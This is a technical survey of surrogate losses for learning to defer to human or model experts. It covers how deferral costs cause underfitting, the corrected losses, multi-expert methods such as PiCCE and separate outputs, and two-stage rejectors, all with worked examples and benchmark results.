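The cross-entropy surrogate gives each option a weight equal to the largest cost on that case minus the option's own cost. With a charge, an expert who is wrong costs $1+c$, which is more than a wrong answer from the classifier. For $c\le1$, the weights become:

| | Weight on the true class | Weight on each other class | Weight on "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|
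| Expert wrong | $1+c$ | $c$ | 0 |
| Expert right | 1 | 0 | $1-c$ |

When the expert is wrong, every wrong class now has a positive weight, because even a wrong class is cheaper than paying for a wrong answer. Averaging over the label and the expert's answer at a fixed $x$ gives

$$\eta_i(x)+c\,(1-a(x))\ \text{ for class } i,\qquad (1-c)\,a(x)\ \text{ for "defer"}.$$

The extra weight $c(1-a)$ is the same for every class, so adding it is a form of label smoothing, a training technique that moves some of the weight from the true label to all the labels equally. Over $K$ classes the extra weight totals $Kc(1-a)$, which grows with $K$. It is zero if there is no deferral cost ($c=0$) or if the expert is never wrong ($a=1$).

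The smoothing leaves the order of the options intact. Adding the same amount to every class doesn't change which class is highest, and the defer weight is at least as large as the top class's weight when

$$\max_i\eta_i+c-ca\le a-ca,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \max_i\eta_i\le a-c.$$

This is the Bayes rule, so the loss is still consistent.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested a slightly different version of the loss, which subtracts each cost from $1+c$ on every case, whether or not the expert is right. The weights are then $\eta_i+c$ for class $i$ and $a$ for deferring. They are still in the correct order, but the smoothing no longer shrinks as the expert improves. The experiment therefore overstates how much the original loss of Mozannar and Sontag underfits, especially when the expert is accurate. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge the difference and note that the original still underfits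 on cases the expert gets wrong.

### An example with 100 classes

Suppose there are 100 classes, the most likely has probability 0.8, and the other 99 share the remaining 0.2 equally. The expert is right with probability 0.7, and the deferral cost is 0.1. The system should answer rather than defer, since 0.8 is more than $0.7-0.1$.

The extra weight per class is $0.1\times0.3=0.03$, so the top class has weight 0.83 and deferring has weight $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. All the weights add up to

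$$1+100\times0.03+0.63=4.63.$$

Dividing by this total gives the ideal outputs in the second row below.

| Loss | Top class | Defer | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| Charge of 0.1, original weights | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Charge of 0.1, version tested in 2022 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.009 |

With the original weights, the 99 unlikely classes together receive 68% of the output, although one of them is correct only 20% of the time. The top output is 0.18 for an answer that is right 80% of the time, so a low output no longer means that the answer is uncertain. Reversing the formula recovers the probabilities but multiplies errors. Even if the total of 4.63 is known exactly, an error of 0.02 in the top output shifts the estimated probability by 9 percentage points.

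Papers on this effect call it underfitting, and "confidence collapse" is not an established name. The closest description of such a collapse is in the 2022 paper's supplementary material, which reports that predictions become much less confident once the one-vs-all loss includes a deferral cost. Montreuil and colleagues use "set-mass collapse" for an unrelated problem, in which a loss depends only on the combined output of all the correct options and so can't rank them.

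### Why the small margins matter

The exact minimizer ranks the options correctly however close their outputs are, but a network trained on finite data only approximates it. Narasimhan and colleagues argue that when the difference between the outputs for the true class and a competitor shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, a small estimation error can reverse their order.

The table below shows how this depends on the deferral cost $c$ when the label is certain and the expert is always wrong. The ideal output is $(1+c)/(1+Kc)$ for the true class and $c/(1+Kc)$ for each other class. The last column gives the difference between the true class's score and any other class's score before the softmax.

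| Charge | True and other class, $K=10$ | True and other class, $K=100$ | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.009 | 2.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 and 0.08 | 0.034 and 0.010 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.18 and 0.09 | 0.020 and 0.010 | 0.69 |

The score difference depends on the deferral cost but not on the number of classes, so the $1/K$ argument is incomplete. More classes still make mistakes more likely, because there are more wrong classes that could outscore the true one. If each wrong class did so on 1% of cases, independently of the others, the classifier would be wrong on about 9% of cases with 10 classes and 63% with 100.

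The smoothing also changes what training mainly optimizes. In the same 100-class case without a deferral cost, the loss can fall to zero, and a tie between the true class and one wrong class gives a loss of at least 0.69. With a deferral cost of 0.1, the lowest possible loss is 49.1, and such a tie adds only 0.49, or 1%. Most of the loss now comes from keeping the scores of the 99 wrong classes equal, which doesn't help the decision.

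Ordinary label smoothing often improves accuracy, but the smoothing here is harmful because it is much stronger. Practitioners typically spread about 10% of the weight evenly over the labels. In this example the share is $Kc/(1+Kc)$, or 91%, and the deferral cost $c$ would have to be about 0.001 to bring it down to 10%. Moderate smoothing can also do harm. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2025) reports that ordinary label smoothing consistently makes a model's uncertainty less useful for rejecting its own mistakes. The paper's setting has no expert or deferral cost, but the result suggests that smoothing could damage the deferral rule even where the classifier remains accurate.

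### The same effect in the one-vs-all loss

Verma and Nalisnick defined their one-vs-all loss only for $c=0$. Narasimhan and colleagues extended it to a positive charge by adding, for every wrong class, a term of weight $c$ that treats the class as correct. At the optimum, the estimates are

$$\sigma(g_k)=\frac{\eta_k+c}{1+c},\qquad \sigma(g_\perp)=\frac{a}{1+c}.$$

The order is again correct, and these outputs do not shrink as $K$ grows. In the example with 100 classes, they are 0.82 for the top class, 0.64 for deferring and 0.093 for each other class. The true probability of each other class is only 0.002, and the class outputs add up to 10. In the 2022 CIFAR-100 experiment, training accuracy fell with this loss too, and the margins between classes dropped more abruptly as soon as the deferral cost was above zero.

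Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, showed that the smoothing affects the whole family of losses that Charusaie and colleagues built from ordinary classification losses. The weights are the same whichever classification loss one puts into the formula. Extending the one-vs-all loss in this way gives a version whose outputs do shrink with the number of classes:

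$$\sigma(g_k)=\frac{\eta_k+c(1-a)}{1+Kc(1-a)}.$$

In the example, the top output is then 0.21 instead of 0.82. The asymmetric softmax underfits for the same reason.

### Giving the extra weight to one class

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the smoothing by training without the deferral cost and adding it in a second step. Liu and colleagues instead change the loss so that they can still train the classifier and deferral rule together.

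Their starting point is that the Bayes rule compares the expert only with the most likely class. That class needs the extra weight $c(1-a)$ to make the comparison with deferral come out right, but the others do not. If the most likely class $y^*$ were known, the weights could be

$$\eta_{y^*}+c(1-a)\ \text{ for } y^*,\qquad \eta_k\ \text{ for every other class},\qquad (1-c)\,a\ \text{ for "defer"}.$$

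In the example with 100 classes, these add up to 1.66 instead of 4.63. The ideal outputs are 0.50 for the top class, 0.38 for deferring and 0.001 for each of the other classes, which are close to their values without a deferral cost.

In practice $y^*$ is unknown, so Liu and colleagues use the class that currently has the highest score. For the cross-entropy version, the loss on one case is

$$-\log p_y-c\,\mathbf 1[m\neq y]\,\log\max_{k\le K}p_k-(1-c)\,\mathbf 1[m=y]\,\log p_\perp.$$

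This loss differs from the original surrogate only in the middle term, where the original sums $-\log p_k$ over all classes. When the expert is wrong, the classifier's current answer gets a total weight of $1+c$ if it is right. If it is wrong, it gets weight $c$ and the true class gets weight 1.

Liu and colleagues proved that this loss is Bayes-consistent with cross-entropy, one-vs-all or asymmetric softmax as the base loss. They first fix the class $i$ that receives the extra weight and find the minimum expected loss for each choice of $i$. This minimum is smallest when $i$ is the most likely class. At the global minimum, the highest-scoring class is therefore the most likely one, and the idealized weights above give the correct deferral decision.

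The guarantee holds only for the global minimum, and the loss is no longer convex, because training can reinforce a wrong answer. In the three-class running example, with probabilities $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, if the charge is $c=0.4$ and the expert is right with probability $a=0.3$, the extra weight is $c(1-a)=0.4\times0.7=0.28$. If class 2 currently has the highest score, its weight rises to 0.58, above class 1's 0.5. Gradient descent can then settle on class 2, although the loss is 0.11 lower at the correct solution. This can happen only if the wrong class is at most $c(1-a)$ less likely than the best one. With a charge of 0.1, the mistake therefore lowers classifier accuracy at that input by at most 10 percentage points. The problem hardly arises on data with nearly certain labels.

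Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on the excess deferral loss that grows with the square root of the excess surrogate loss, like the earlier bounds for cross-entropy. For the classifier alone, they obtained a linear bound on inputs where the expert's accuracy is at most some $\beta$. With cross-entropy, a suitable factor is

$$\frac{1}{\log\big(1+c(1-\beta)\big)}.$$

For a charge of 0.1 and $\beta=0.5$, this factor is about 20, so an excess surrogate loss of 0.001 allows about 2 percentage points of excess classifier error. The bound becomes useless as the charge goes to zero or the expert becomes perfect, but in both cases there is also little smoothing to remove.

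### How much the change helped

In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared the original and modified losses on CIFAR-100, using a 28-layer network. Their simulated expert gave the true label 94% of the time on the first 50 classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the deferral loss, which includes both mistakes and deferral costs, averaged over five runs and multiplied by 100.

| Charge (2024 test) | Cross-entropy, original → modified | One-vs-all, original → modified | Asymmetric softmax, original → modified |
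|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.18 → 20.56 | 24.69 → 22.86 | 22.11 → 21.71 |
| 0.2 | 25.37 → 22.37 | 31.45 → 23.60 | 26.30 → 22.55 |
| 0.3 | 31.65 → 23.76 | 42.66 → 23.99 | 30.65 → 23.24 |
| 0.4 | 35.32 → 24.41 | 50.65 → 25.20 | 35.11 → 23.42 |

Some increase with the charge is natural, because each deferral adds more to the loss. But a system can always avoid the charge by never deferring. In a parallel test with a less accurate expert and a charge of 0.4, the modified asymmetric softmax answered 98.8% of the images itself and had a deferral loss of 24.04, so its classifier alone must have had an error rate of at most about 25%. All three original losses did much worse than that at the same charge.

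The difference came mostly from wrong answers. At a charge of 0.4, coverage was 87.1% with the original cross-entropy surrogate and 88.1% with the modified one, so charges made up about 5 points of each system's total loss. Subtracting them leaves an error rate of about 30% with the original surrogate and 20% with the modified one. Liu and colleagues also plotted the error rate of the classifier alone. As the charge rose on CIFAR-100, this rate stayed almost constant with the modified losses but grew sharply with the original ones. It grew most with the version of the one-vs-all loss whose outputs shrink as the number of classes increases.

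The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where there were ten classes and the network was different. At a charge of 0.4, the modification lowered the deferral loss of the cross-entropy surrogate from 19.24 to 15.20 when the training data was augmented with altered copies of the images. Without augmentation the loss fell from 27.96 to 26.28, and at charges of 0.1 and 0.2 there was no difference. This fits the prediction that smoothing does more harm when there are many classes, though the tasks also differ in difficulty.

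In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) accept this account of the single-expert problem and describe the problem as successfully mitigated. But they found that with several experts, the classifier can underfit even without a deferral cost, for a reason that this modification does not address.

Losses of a different form can also avoid the smoothing. With mean absolute error, the loss on a case that the expert gets wrong is $1-p_y+c\,p_\perp$, which penalizes deferring without giving any weight to the wrong classes. However, its gradient is weak on badly misclassified cases. Narasimhan and colleagues suggested a hinge loss with scores that sum to zero. Under this loss, the best option's ideal score stays at least 1 above the others, however many classes there are. They did not test it, and they noted that its kinks and the constraint on the scores make it awkward to train.

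### Underfitting and deliberate specialization

A classifier trained jointly with a deferral rule may be less accurate over all inputs than one trained alone, because it doesn't have to be accurate on inputs that the expert will answer. Low accuracy over all inputs is therefore not enough to show that the loss has failed.

Raising the deferral cost can distinguish underfitting from specialization. A higher cost makes deferral worthwhile on fewer inputs, so a specialized classifier has to cover more of them, and its accuracy over all inputs should rise toward that of a classifier trained alone. In the 2022 and 2024 experiments, the classifier's accuracy fell instead. Specialization should also improve the whole system, or at least not harm it, but these systems did worse than a classifier that never deferred.

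The original surrogate smooths most where the classifier is most needed, because the extra weight $c(1-a)$ is largest where the expert is usually wrong. In the CIFAR-100 test with the 94% expert and a deferral cost of 0.1, the ideal output for the true class of a clearly labeled image is about 0.41 in the 50 classes the expert knows. It is about 0.10 in the other 50, where the expert guesses and the classifier has to answer.

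## What happens to these losses when there are several experts

With $J$ experts, the system must decide whether to defer and, if so, to which expert. Let $a_j(x)$ be the probability that expert $j$ is right given $x$. Without fees, the best rule picks either the most likely class or the most accurate expert at $x$, whichever is more likely to be right. Adding an expert therefore never makes the best possible system worse.

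In 2023, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick extended the cross-entropy surrogate to this setting by giving each expert its own defer label $\perp_j$. One softmax covers all $K+J$ scores, and the loss adds a reward for every expert who is right:

$$-\log p_y(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf 1[m_j=y]\log p_{\perp_j}(x).$$

By the same argument as for one expert, the optimal outputs are

$$\frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+A(x)}\ \text{ for class } y,\qquad \frac{a_j(x)}{1+A(x)}\ \text{ for expert } j,\qquad A(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_j(x).$$

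The outputs are in the right order, so this additive surrogate is Bayes-consistent. But $A(x)$, which Liu and colleagues call the expert aggregation term, can be as large as $J$.

Identical copies of one expert show the effect clearly, because they add no information. In the running example, the class probabilities are $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and the expert is right with probability 0.6, so deferring is best however many copies there are. The optimal outputs still change:

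| Copies of the expert | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.176 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

The gap between the two most likely classes falls from 0.125 to 0.015. Liu and colleagues argue that this flattening makes the right class harder to identify, so the classifier underfits even without a deferral cost. The smoothing caused by a deferral cost also shrinks the differences between scores. Here, the ratio between classes 1 and 2 stays at 5 to 3 and their scores differ by 0.51 in every row, so flatter outputs explain only part of the underfitting.

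### The dog experts

Liu and colleagues tested the effect in 2026 on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include 120 dog breeds. Each simulated expert specialized in five breeds that no other expert covered. It correctly classified 88% of images of those breeds (85% according to a figure caption) and 75% of images of other dogs, and it guessed on everything else. Going from 4 to 20 experts gives 80 more breeds a specialist, which could raise system accuracy by about one percentage point.

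Instead, system error with the additive surrogate rose from 42.74% to 48.00%, and the classifier's standalone accuracy fell. Coverage stayed near 89%. If nearly all the deferred images were dogs, the experts' mistakes account for at most 3 percentage points of system error in either case. The classifier's error rate on the images that were not deferred must then have risen from about 45% to about 51%.

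Most of those images were not dogs, which is a problem for the flattening explanation. On images without dogs, the experts are almost never right, so $A(x)$ is about 0.02 and the optimal class outputs barely change. The damage probably reached these images through the network's shared features.

The one-vs-all loss did even worse, with system error rising from 45.77% to 66.56%. Its optimal class estimates are the true probabilities for any number of experts, so flattening of the optimal outputs can't explain any of this increase.

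### Rewarding one correct expert

Liu and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of rewarding only the expert with the highest score, and only when that expert is right, because the resulting loss is discontinuous. Suppose two experts each have an output of about 0.3, and only the first is right. The expert part of the loss is $-\log 0.3\approx1.20$ when the first is slightly ahead, but it jumps down to zero when the second moves ahead, so the loss is lower when the wrong expert leads.

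Their own loss, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), first discards the experts who are wrong on the training case and then rewards the highest-scored of the rest:

$$-\log p_y(x)-\log\max_{j:\,m_j=y}p_{\perp_j}(x),$$

with no second term if every expert is wrong. When the lead passes from one correct expert to another, their outputs are equal, so the loss has a kink but no jump. It isn't convex, because the negative logarithm of a maximum is not.

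On average, PiCCE weights each expert by the probability that it is right and every expert with a higher current score is wrong. These weights add up to the probability $V(x)$ that at least one expert is right, which is at most 1. The optimal class outputs are therefore $\eta_y/(1+V)$. With identical copies, $V$ stays at 0.6, and the optimum is the same as for a single expert, with the whole 0.375 going to one copy.

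The consistency theorem for PiCCE needs a condition on the experts. At every input there must be a single most accurate expert. Adding that expert to any group of the others must also raise the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding a different expert would. Under this condition, minimizing PiCCE over all functions gives the Bayes rule, with either cross-entropy or one-vs-all as the base loss. With cross-entropy, dividing the outputs by the total output of the classes recovers the class probabilities and the best expert's accuracy. (The printed formula for that accuracy differs from the one in the proof, which is the correct one.)

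Liu and colleagues call the condition mild and note that it is not necessary, but PiCCE can fail without it. Suppose a generalist is right 50% of the time, and two specialists are each right 45% of the time but never on the same case. Whenever the generalist is right, one of the specialists is too, each equally often. Ranking the generalist first gives it a weight of 0.5 and each specialist 0.2, while ranking the specialists first gives them 0.45 each and the generalist 0. The second ranking's loss is lower by 0.27, so at the optimum the generalist's output is zero and the system never consults its best expert.

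In the experiments, PiCCE removed the harm from adding experts. The table shows system error with the fewest and the most experts.

| 2026 test | Additive cross-entropy | PiCCE, cross-entropy | One-vs-all | PiCCE, one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4 → 20 dog experts | 42.74% → 48.00% | 42.10% → 41.32% | 45.77% → 66.56% | 42.41% → 42.25% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 → 20 animal experts | 18.48% → 21.13% | 18.32% → 18.11% | 19.46% → 22.91% | 19.10% → 18.63% |
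| Mouse bone images, 2 → 8 human annotators | 15.17% → 16.72% | 15.23% → 13.35% | 14.91% → 16.72% | 14.06% → 13.03% |

The dog experts' gain of 0.8 points with cross-entropy is close to the one point that the extra specialists could provide. The mouse bone test gives the best evidence from human experts, because eight professionals had labeled every image. A test on a second medical dataset used only two real pathologists and simulated the other experts.

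### Correct experts that lose the selection

Montreuil and colleagues replied in 2026 with an analysis of what each loss does to the scores during training. Let $b$ be the number of experts who are right on a case. With the additive surrogate, the gradient for score $i$ is

$$(1+b)\,p_i-\mathbf 1[\text{option } i \text{ is right}],$$

where the right options are the true class and every correct expert. If six of eight experts are right, the factor $1+b$ is 7. The upper limit on the loss's curvature also rises, from 1/2 for ordinary cross-entropy to 7/2. Cases on which many experts agree are often easy, so training puts the most weight where the choice between classifier and expert matters least.

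This fits the dog experiment better than flattening does. With 20 experts, the average factor is about 16 on dog images and about 1 on the rest, so dogs, which make up 12% of the images, carry about 68% of the total weight. With 4 experts, they carry about 35%. PiCCE caps the factor at 2, which keeps the dogs' share near 21%.

However, the gradient itself changes less than the factor implies, because the outputs $p_i$ shrink as options are added. When Montreuil and colleagues measured trained linear models with 1 to 32 experts, the average gradient length rose only from 0.59 to 0.61. The largest curvature rose from 0.82 to 1.12, far below the theoretical limit of 16.5.

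They object to how PiCCE treats correct experts with lower scores. When at least one expert is right, the gradient for each output is $2p_i$, with 1 subtracted for the true class and for the selected expert. If two correct experts have outputs of 0.30 and 0.20, their gradients are $-0.40$ and $+0.40$. Gradient descent then raises the first score and lowers the second, although both experts were right. This does no harm if the second expert is a redundant copy of the first, but it can suppress a specialist whose correct answers mostly coincide with a generalist's.

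They built such a case with two experts and linear models. In a region with 15% of the data, the specialist is right 75% of the time, and the generalist and the best class prediction are each right 60% of the time. The generalist is also right on 73% of the cases there that the specialist gets right. Elsewhere, the best class prediction is right 90% of the time, the generalist 45% and the specialist 15%. In five runs, PiCCE never chose the specialist in the region where the specialist was best. Its system accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the one-vs-all loss and asymmetric softmax, which chose the specialist there about 99% of the time.

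This result is consistent with PiCCE's theorem, which describes the global minimum. The theorem applies here because, with two experts, its condition only requires that their accuracies differ. If the specialist leads in its region, the best outputs are 0.42 for the specialist and 0.03 for the generalist. If the generalist leads, the best outputs are 0.11 for the specialist and 0.33 for the generalist. Both solutions are local minima, and the correct one has a loss 0.26 lower, but gradient descent can't easily move from one to the other.

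Montreuil and colleagues attribute the generalist's lead to random initialization, but chance alone would probably have favored the specialist in some of the five runs. The generalist more likely leads because it is right three times as often in the rest of the data, and a linear model shares most of its weights across regions.

They find some defect in every earlier loss:

| Loss | Defect during training with several experts |
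|---|---|
| Additive cross-entropy | The weight of a case grows with the number of correct experts |
| PiCCE | Correct experts that lose the selection get lower scores |
| Mean absolute error | One case cannot rank the correct experts, and the gradient is weak when they have little output |
| Asymmetric softmax | Errors in all $J$ expert estimates add up in the gradient for the classes |
| One-vs-all | The class estimates need not sum to 1 |

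These defects differ in severity. A model trained with mean absolute error, the loss of Mao and colleagues, can still learn which expert is better across many cases, because the better expert is right more often. The one-vs-all entry doesn't involve the number of experts, so it doesn't explain why that loss did so badly with 20 dog experts.

### Separate outputs for classes and experts

The alternative that Montreuil and colleagues propose uses a softmax $p$ over the $K$ classes alone and a separate logistic output $u_j=\sigma(s_j)$ for each expert, where $s_j$ is the expert's score. The loss is

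$$-\log p_y-w\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbf 1[m_j=y]\log u_j+\mathbf 1[m_j\neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Big),$$

with a weight $w>0$ per expert. The system answers if the largest class output is at least as high as the largest expert output, and otherwise defers to the expert with the largest output.

At the optimum, $p_y=\eta_y$ and $u_j=a_j$. In the running example, the outputs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the classes and 0.6 for each copy of the expert, however many copies there are. The gradient for an expert's score is $w(u_j-1)$ when the expert is right and $w\,u_j$ when the expert is wrong. This gradient does not depend on the other experts, and the gradient for the class scores is the same as in ordinary classification.

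If $\Delta_{\text{sur}}$ is the excess surrogate loss, the excess deferral loss is at most

$$\max\!\Big(2\sqrt2,\ \sqrt{2/w}\Big)\sqrt{\Delta_{\text{sur}}}.$$

For $w\ge1/4$ the constant is about 2.83, whatever the number of experts. The guarantee still weakens with more experts, because $\Delta_{\text{sur}}$ is a sum that includes the estimation error for each one. If each expert adds 0.001 to this sum and the class estimates are perfect, the limit is 9 percentage points for one expert and 44 points for 24 experts.

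Their main image test used CIFAR-10 with simulated experts. The best expert was right 70% of the time, and each further expert was one percentage point less accurate. Whenever a weaker expert was right, all the better ones were too, so the extra experts could not correct any of the best expert's mistakes.

| CIFAR-10, 8 → 32 experts (2026 test) | System accuracy | Accuracy of the classifier alone |
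|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8% → 91.9% | 90.9% → 90.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, no deferral | 91.0% → 90.8% | 91.0% → 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% → 88.0% | 87.5% → 84.4% |
| PiCCE, cross-entropy | 85.8% → 85.9% | 88.8% → 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% → 78.3% | 83.1% → 68.0% |
| Additive cross-entropy | 81.5% → 71.2% | 90.2% → 87.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 70.3% → 70.3% | 10.5% → 10.5% |

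PiCCE again stayed stable as the pool grew, but it deferred more than a third of the images to experts who were less accurate than its classifier. With the additive surrogate, system accuracy fell by 10 points and classifier accuracy by 3. Most of the system's drop came from deferring more images, since coverage fell from 53% to 31%. The system trained with mean absolute error deferred every image.

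The separate-output loss had an advantage in this comparison because Montreuil and colleagues chose its expert weight, $w=1/2$, on validation data. The one-vs-all loss has the same independent expert terms, but their weight is fixed at 1. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the gap between the two losses comes from the softmax over the classes and how much from the lower expert weight.

The differences were small with human annotators on CIFAR-10H. With 20 annotators, system accuracy was 96.1% for separate outputs and 95.6% for one-vs-all, with standard deviations of about half a point. Annotators could be included if they had labeled at least 200 of the 10,000 images, and estimates replaced the missing labels, so the experiment relied only partly on human answers.

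### What full separation gives up

The argument for joint training was that a limited classifier should use its capacity on inputs that the expert gets wrong. With separate outputs, the class scores receive no gradient from the experts' answers. If the two parts also share no features, ordinary training would produce the same classifier, and the method becomes the confidence comparison. This was the situation on CIFAR-10H, where Montreuil and colleagues froze the network and trained only the last layer. The classifier's accuracy, about 89%, matched that of an ordinary classifier, which this setup made almost inevitable.

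Using separate outputs can lead to avoidable errors. Suppose the classifier must give the same answer to every input, while the expert's estimated accuracy can vary. On 60% of inputs the label is 1 and the expert is always right. On the other 40% the label is 2 and the expert is always wrong. The system would make no errors if its classifier answered 2 and it deferred the first group to the expert. With separate outputs, the class estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the classifier answers 1. The system still defers the first group, but it gets the entire second group wrong, so its error rate is 40%.

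Minimizing the additive surrogate or PiCCE leads to the same mistake here, so separation is no worse than either. Minimizing the loss of Mao and colleagues does yield the perfect system, because that loss is realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent even with several experts. It does not train the classifier to fit cases that a correct expert takes. In the CIFAR-10 test, however, training with this loss never produced a usable classifier.

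When the classifier and the deferral rule share a trainable network, the experts' answers can still influence the classifier through its features. On Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from terrain, the classifier trained with five model experts reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the same kind of model trained alone. The shared features may have helped. With deferral, the system's accuracy was 93.4%, so the classifier would have done better by answering every case itself.

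Shared features also don't let the classifier ignore a case, because the class part of the loss keeps its full weight on every label. This should reduce accuracy most for small classifiers that cannot fit all the data, as in Mozannar and Sontag's two-group problem. The synthetic tests of Montreuil and colleagues do not test this situation, since a linear classifier can make the best class prediction wherever the system should answer, without losing accuracy elsewhere.

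## Training the deferral rule after the classifier

Two-stage training fits the deferral rule to a classifier that is already trained and stays fixed. Such a classifier is often already available. Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give the example of a large language model, which could take weeks or months to retrain together with a deferral rule. Two-stage training can also avoid the underfitting that a deferral cost causes in joint training, because the classifier's loss need not include that cost.

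Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the fixed classifier's answer is right given $x$. The expected loss is $1-b(x)$ for answering and $1-a(x)+c$ for deferring, so the best rule for this classifier defers when $b(x)\le a(x)-c$. This is the Bayes rule with $b(x)$ in place of its highest possible value, $\max_y\eta_y(x)$. A poor classifier leads to more deferral, and no deferral rule can recover the accuracy lost on inputs where the expert is no better than the classifier.

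### Two post-hoc estimators

Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two methods in 2022. The first, threshold correction, estimates the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy without any deferral cost. The system then defers when

$$\max_y\hat\eta_y(x)\le\hat a(x)-c.$$

This is the confidence comparison with the cost added after training, so one trained model works for every value of $c$. The network has a softmax over the classes and a logistic output for the expert, and its loss is the sum of the two log losses. For a single expert, this is the separate-output loss of the previous section with $w=1$.

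By the same argument as for the asymmetric softmax, the system's excess deferral loss is at most

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_y|\hat\eta_y(x)-\eta_y(x)|\Big]+\mathbb E\big[|\hat a(x)-a(x)|\big].$$

The published bound has the same two terms with larger factors, $1+c$ and 2.

The second method freezes the classifier $h$ and trains a rejector score $r(x)$, deferring when the score is positive. With the logistic loss $\phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$, the rejector's loss is

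$$\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y]\,\phi(r(x))+\big(\mathbf 1[m\ne y]+c\big)\,\phi(-r(x)).$$

The first term raises the score when the classifier is wrong. The second lowers it when the expert is wrong or charges a fee. At the optimum,

$$\sigma(r(x))=\frac{1-b(x)}{(1-b(x))+(1-a(x)+c)},$$

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when deferring is cheaper. In the running example, a classifier that answers class 1 is right half the time and the expert is right 60% of the time. Without a fee, the optimal value is $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ and the system defers. With a fee of 0.2 it is $0.5/1.1\approx0.45$ and the system answers.

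The rejector only has to learn which option is better, whereas threshold correction needs accurate probabilities. This difference mattered in a 2022 test on synthetic data with linear models, which estimate probabilities poorly. Across 250 trials, rejector training matched or beat the cross-entropy and one-vs-all surrogates at most deferral rates, and it did better than threshold correction. With neural networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both methods beat the joint surrogates at most deferral rates, with threshold correction slightly ahead. The gains were largest when the fee was high and the system deferred few images.

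These tests do not isolate the effect of keeping the expert out of the first stage. Before training the rejector, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the classifier with the cross-entropy surrogate at $c=0$, which removed the deferral cost but still let the expert's answers influence the classifier. They also acknowledge that any weakness in the classifier carries over to the final system.

### Surrogates for a fixed classifier and several experts

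In 2023, Mao and colleagues designed losses for choosing between a fixed classifier and $J$ experts. Let $\kappa_j(x,y)$ be the cost of expert $j$, between 0 and 1. A softmax over $J+1$ options gives an output $p_0$ for keeping the case and $p_j$ for each expert. With the log loss, the rejector minimizes

$$-\mathbf 1[h(x)=y]\log p_0-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-\kappa_j)\log p_j.$$

Training changes only the experts' scores and leaves the score for keeping the case fixed at zero or at the classifier's highest class score. Without fees, the optimal outputs are proportional to $b(x)$ and the expert accuracies $a_j(x)$. In the running example with one expert, they are $0.5/1.1\approx0.45$ and $0.6/1.1\approx0.55$, so the system defers.

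Let $\epsilon_1$ be the classifier's excess cross-entropy and $\epsilon_2$ the rejector's excess loss. If the minimizability gaps are zero, the excess deferral loss is at most

$$\sqrt{2\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{2(1+J)\,\epsilon_2}.$$

The second term follows from the earlier Pinsker argument for the cross-entropy surrogate, though the published theorem has a different constant. With three experts and both errors at 0.001, the limit is about 13 percentage points. When the classifier is fixed, training the rejector better can reduce only the second term.

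The 2023 experiments used a 4-layer ResNet as the classifier and ResNets with 10, 16 and 28 layers as the experts. The table gives system accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with deferral fees of 0.10 to 0.14, and on CIFAR-10, with fees of 0.30 to 0.34.

| 2023 test | Classifier alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no fee | 91.12% | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
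| SVHN, with fees | 91.12% | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |
| CIFAR-10, no fee | 70.56% | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
| CIFAR-10, with fees | 70.56% | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |

When deferring carries no penalty, the obvious alternative is to have the largest network classify every input. The comparison does not include that system, so the improvement may come from access to better networks as much as from good routing.

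### A narrow guarantee and its repair

Mao and colleagues also proved that minimizing their two-stage losses yields a zero-loss system when one exists, but only if each expert's cost is constant. Constant costs suit the reject option, to which Mao's dissertation applies the same two-stage design. But, as with the single-stage losses, we then learn little about deferral from the guarantee, because a zero-loss system never defers if every deferral has a positive cost.

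The guarantee fails when the cost is the expert's error. If the classifier and the expert are both right, the loss is $-\log p_0-\log p_1$, which is at least $2\log 2$ and penalizes any clear preference between them. For example, suppose the rejector's score is $r(x)=wx+v$ and the inputs lie at three points on a line.

| Position $x$ | Share of cases | Who is right | 2023 two-stage loss | 2022 rejector loss |
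|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 10% | Classifier only | $\phi(-r)$ | $\phi(-r)$ |
| $1$ | 10% | Expert only | $\phi(r)$ | $\phi(r)$ |
| $10$ | 80% | Both | $\phi(r)+\phi(-r)$ | $0$ |

The rule $r(x)=x$ makes no mistakes. But the 2023 loss is lowest near $w=0.022$ and $v=-0.198$, because the cases at $x=10$ keep their score close to zero. The score at $x=1$ is then about $-0.18$, so the system keeps the cases at $x=1$ and gets them all wrong. Scaling up $r(x)=x$ brings the 2022 rejector loss to zero.

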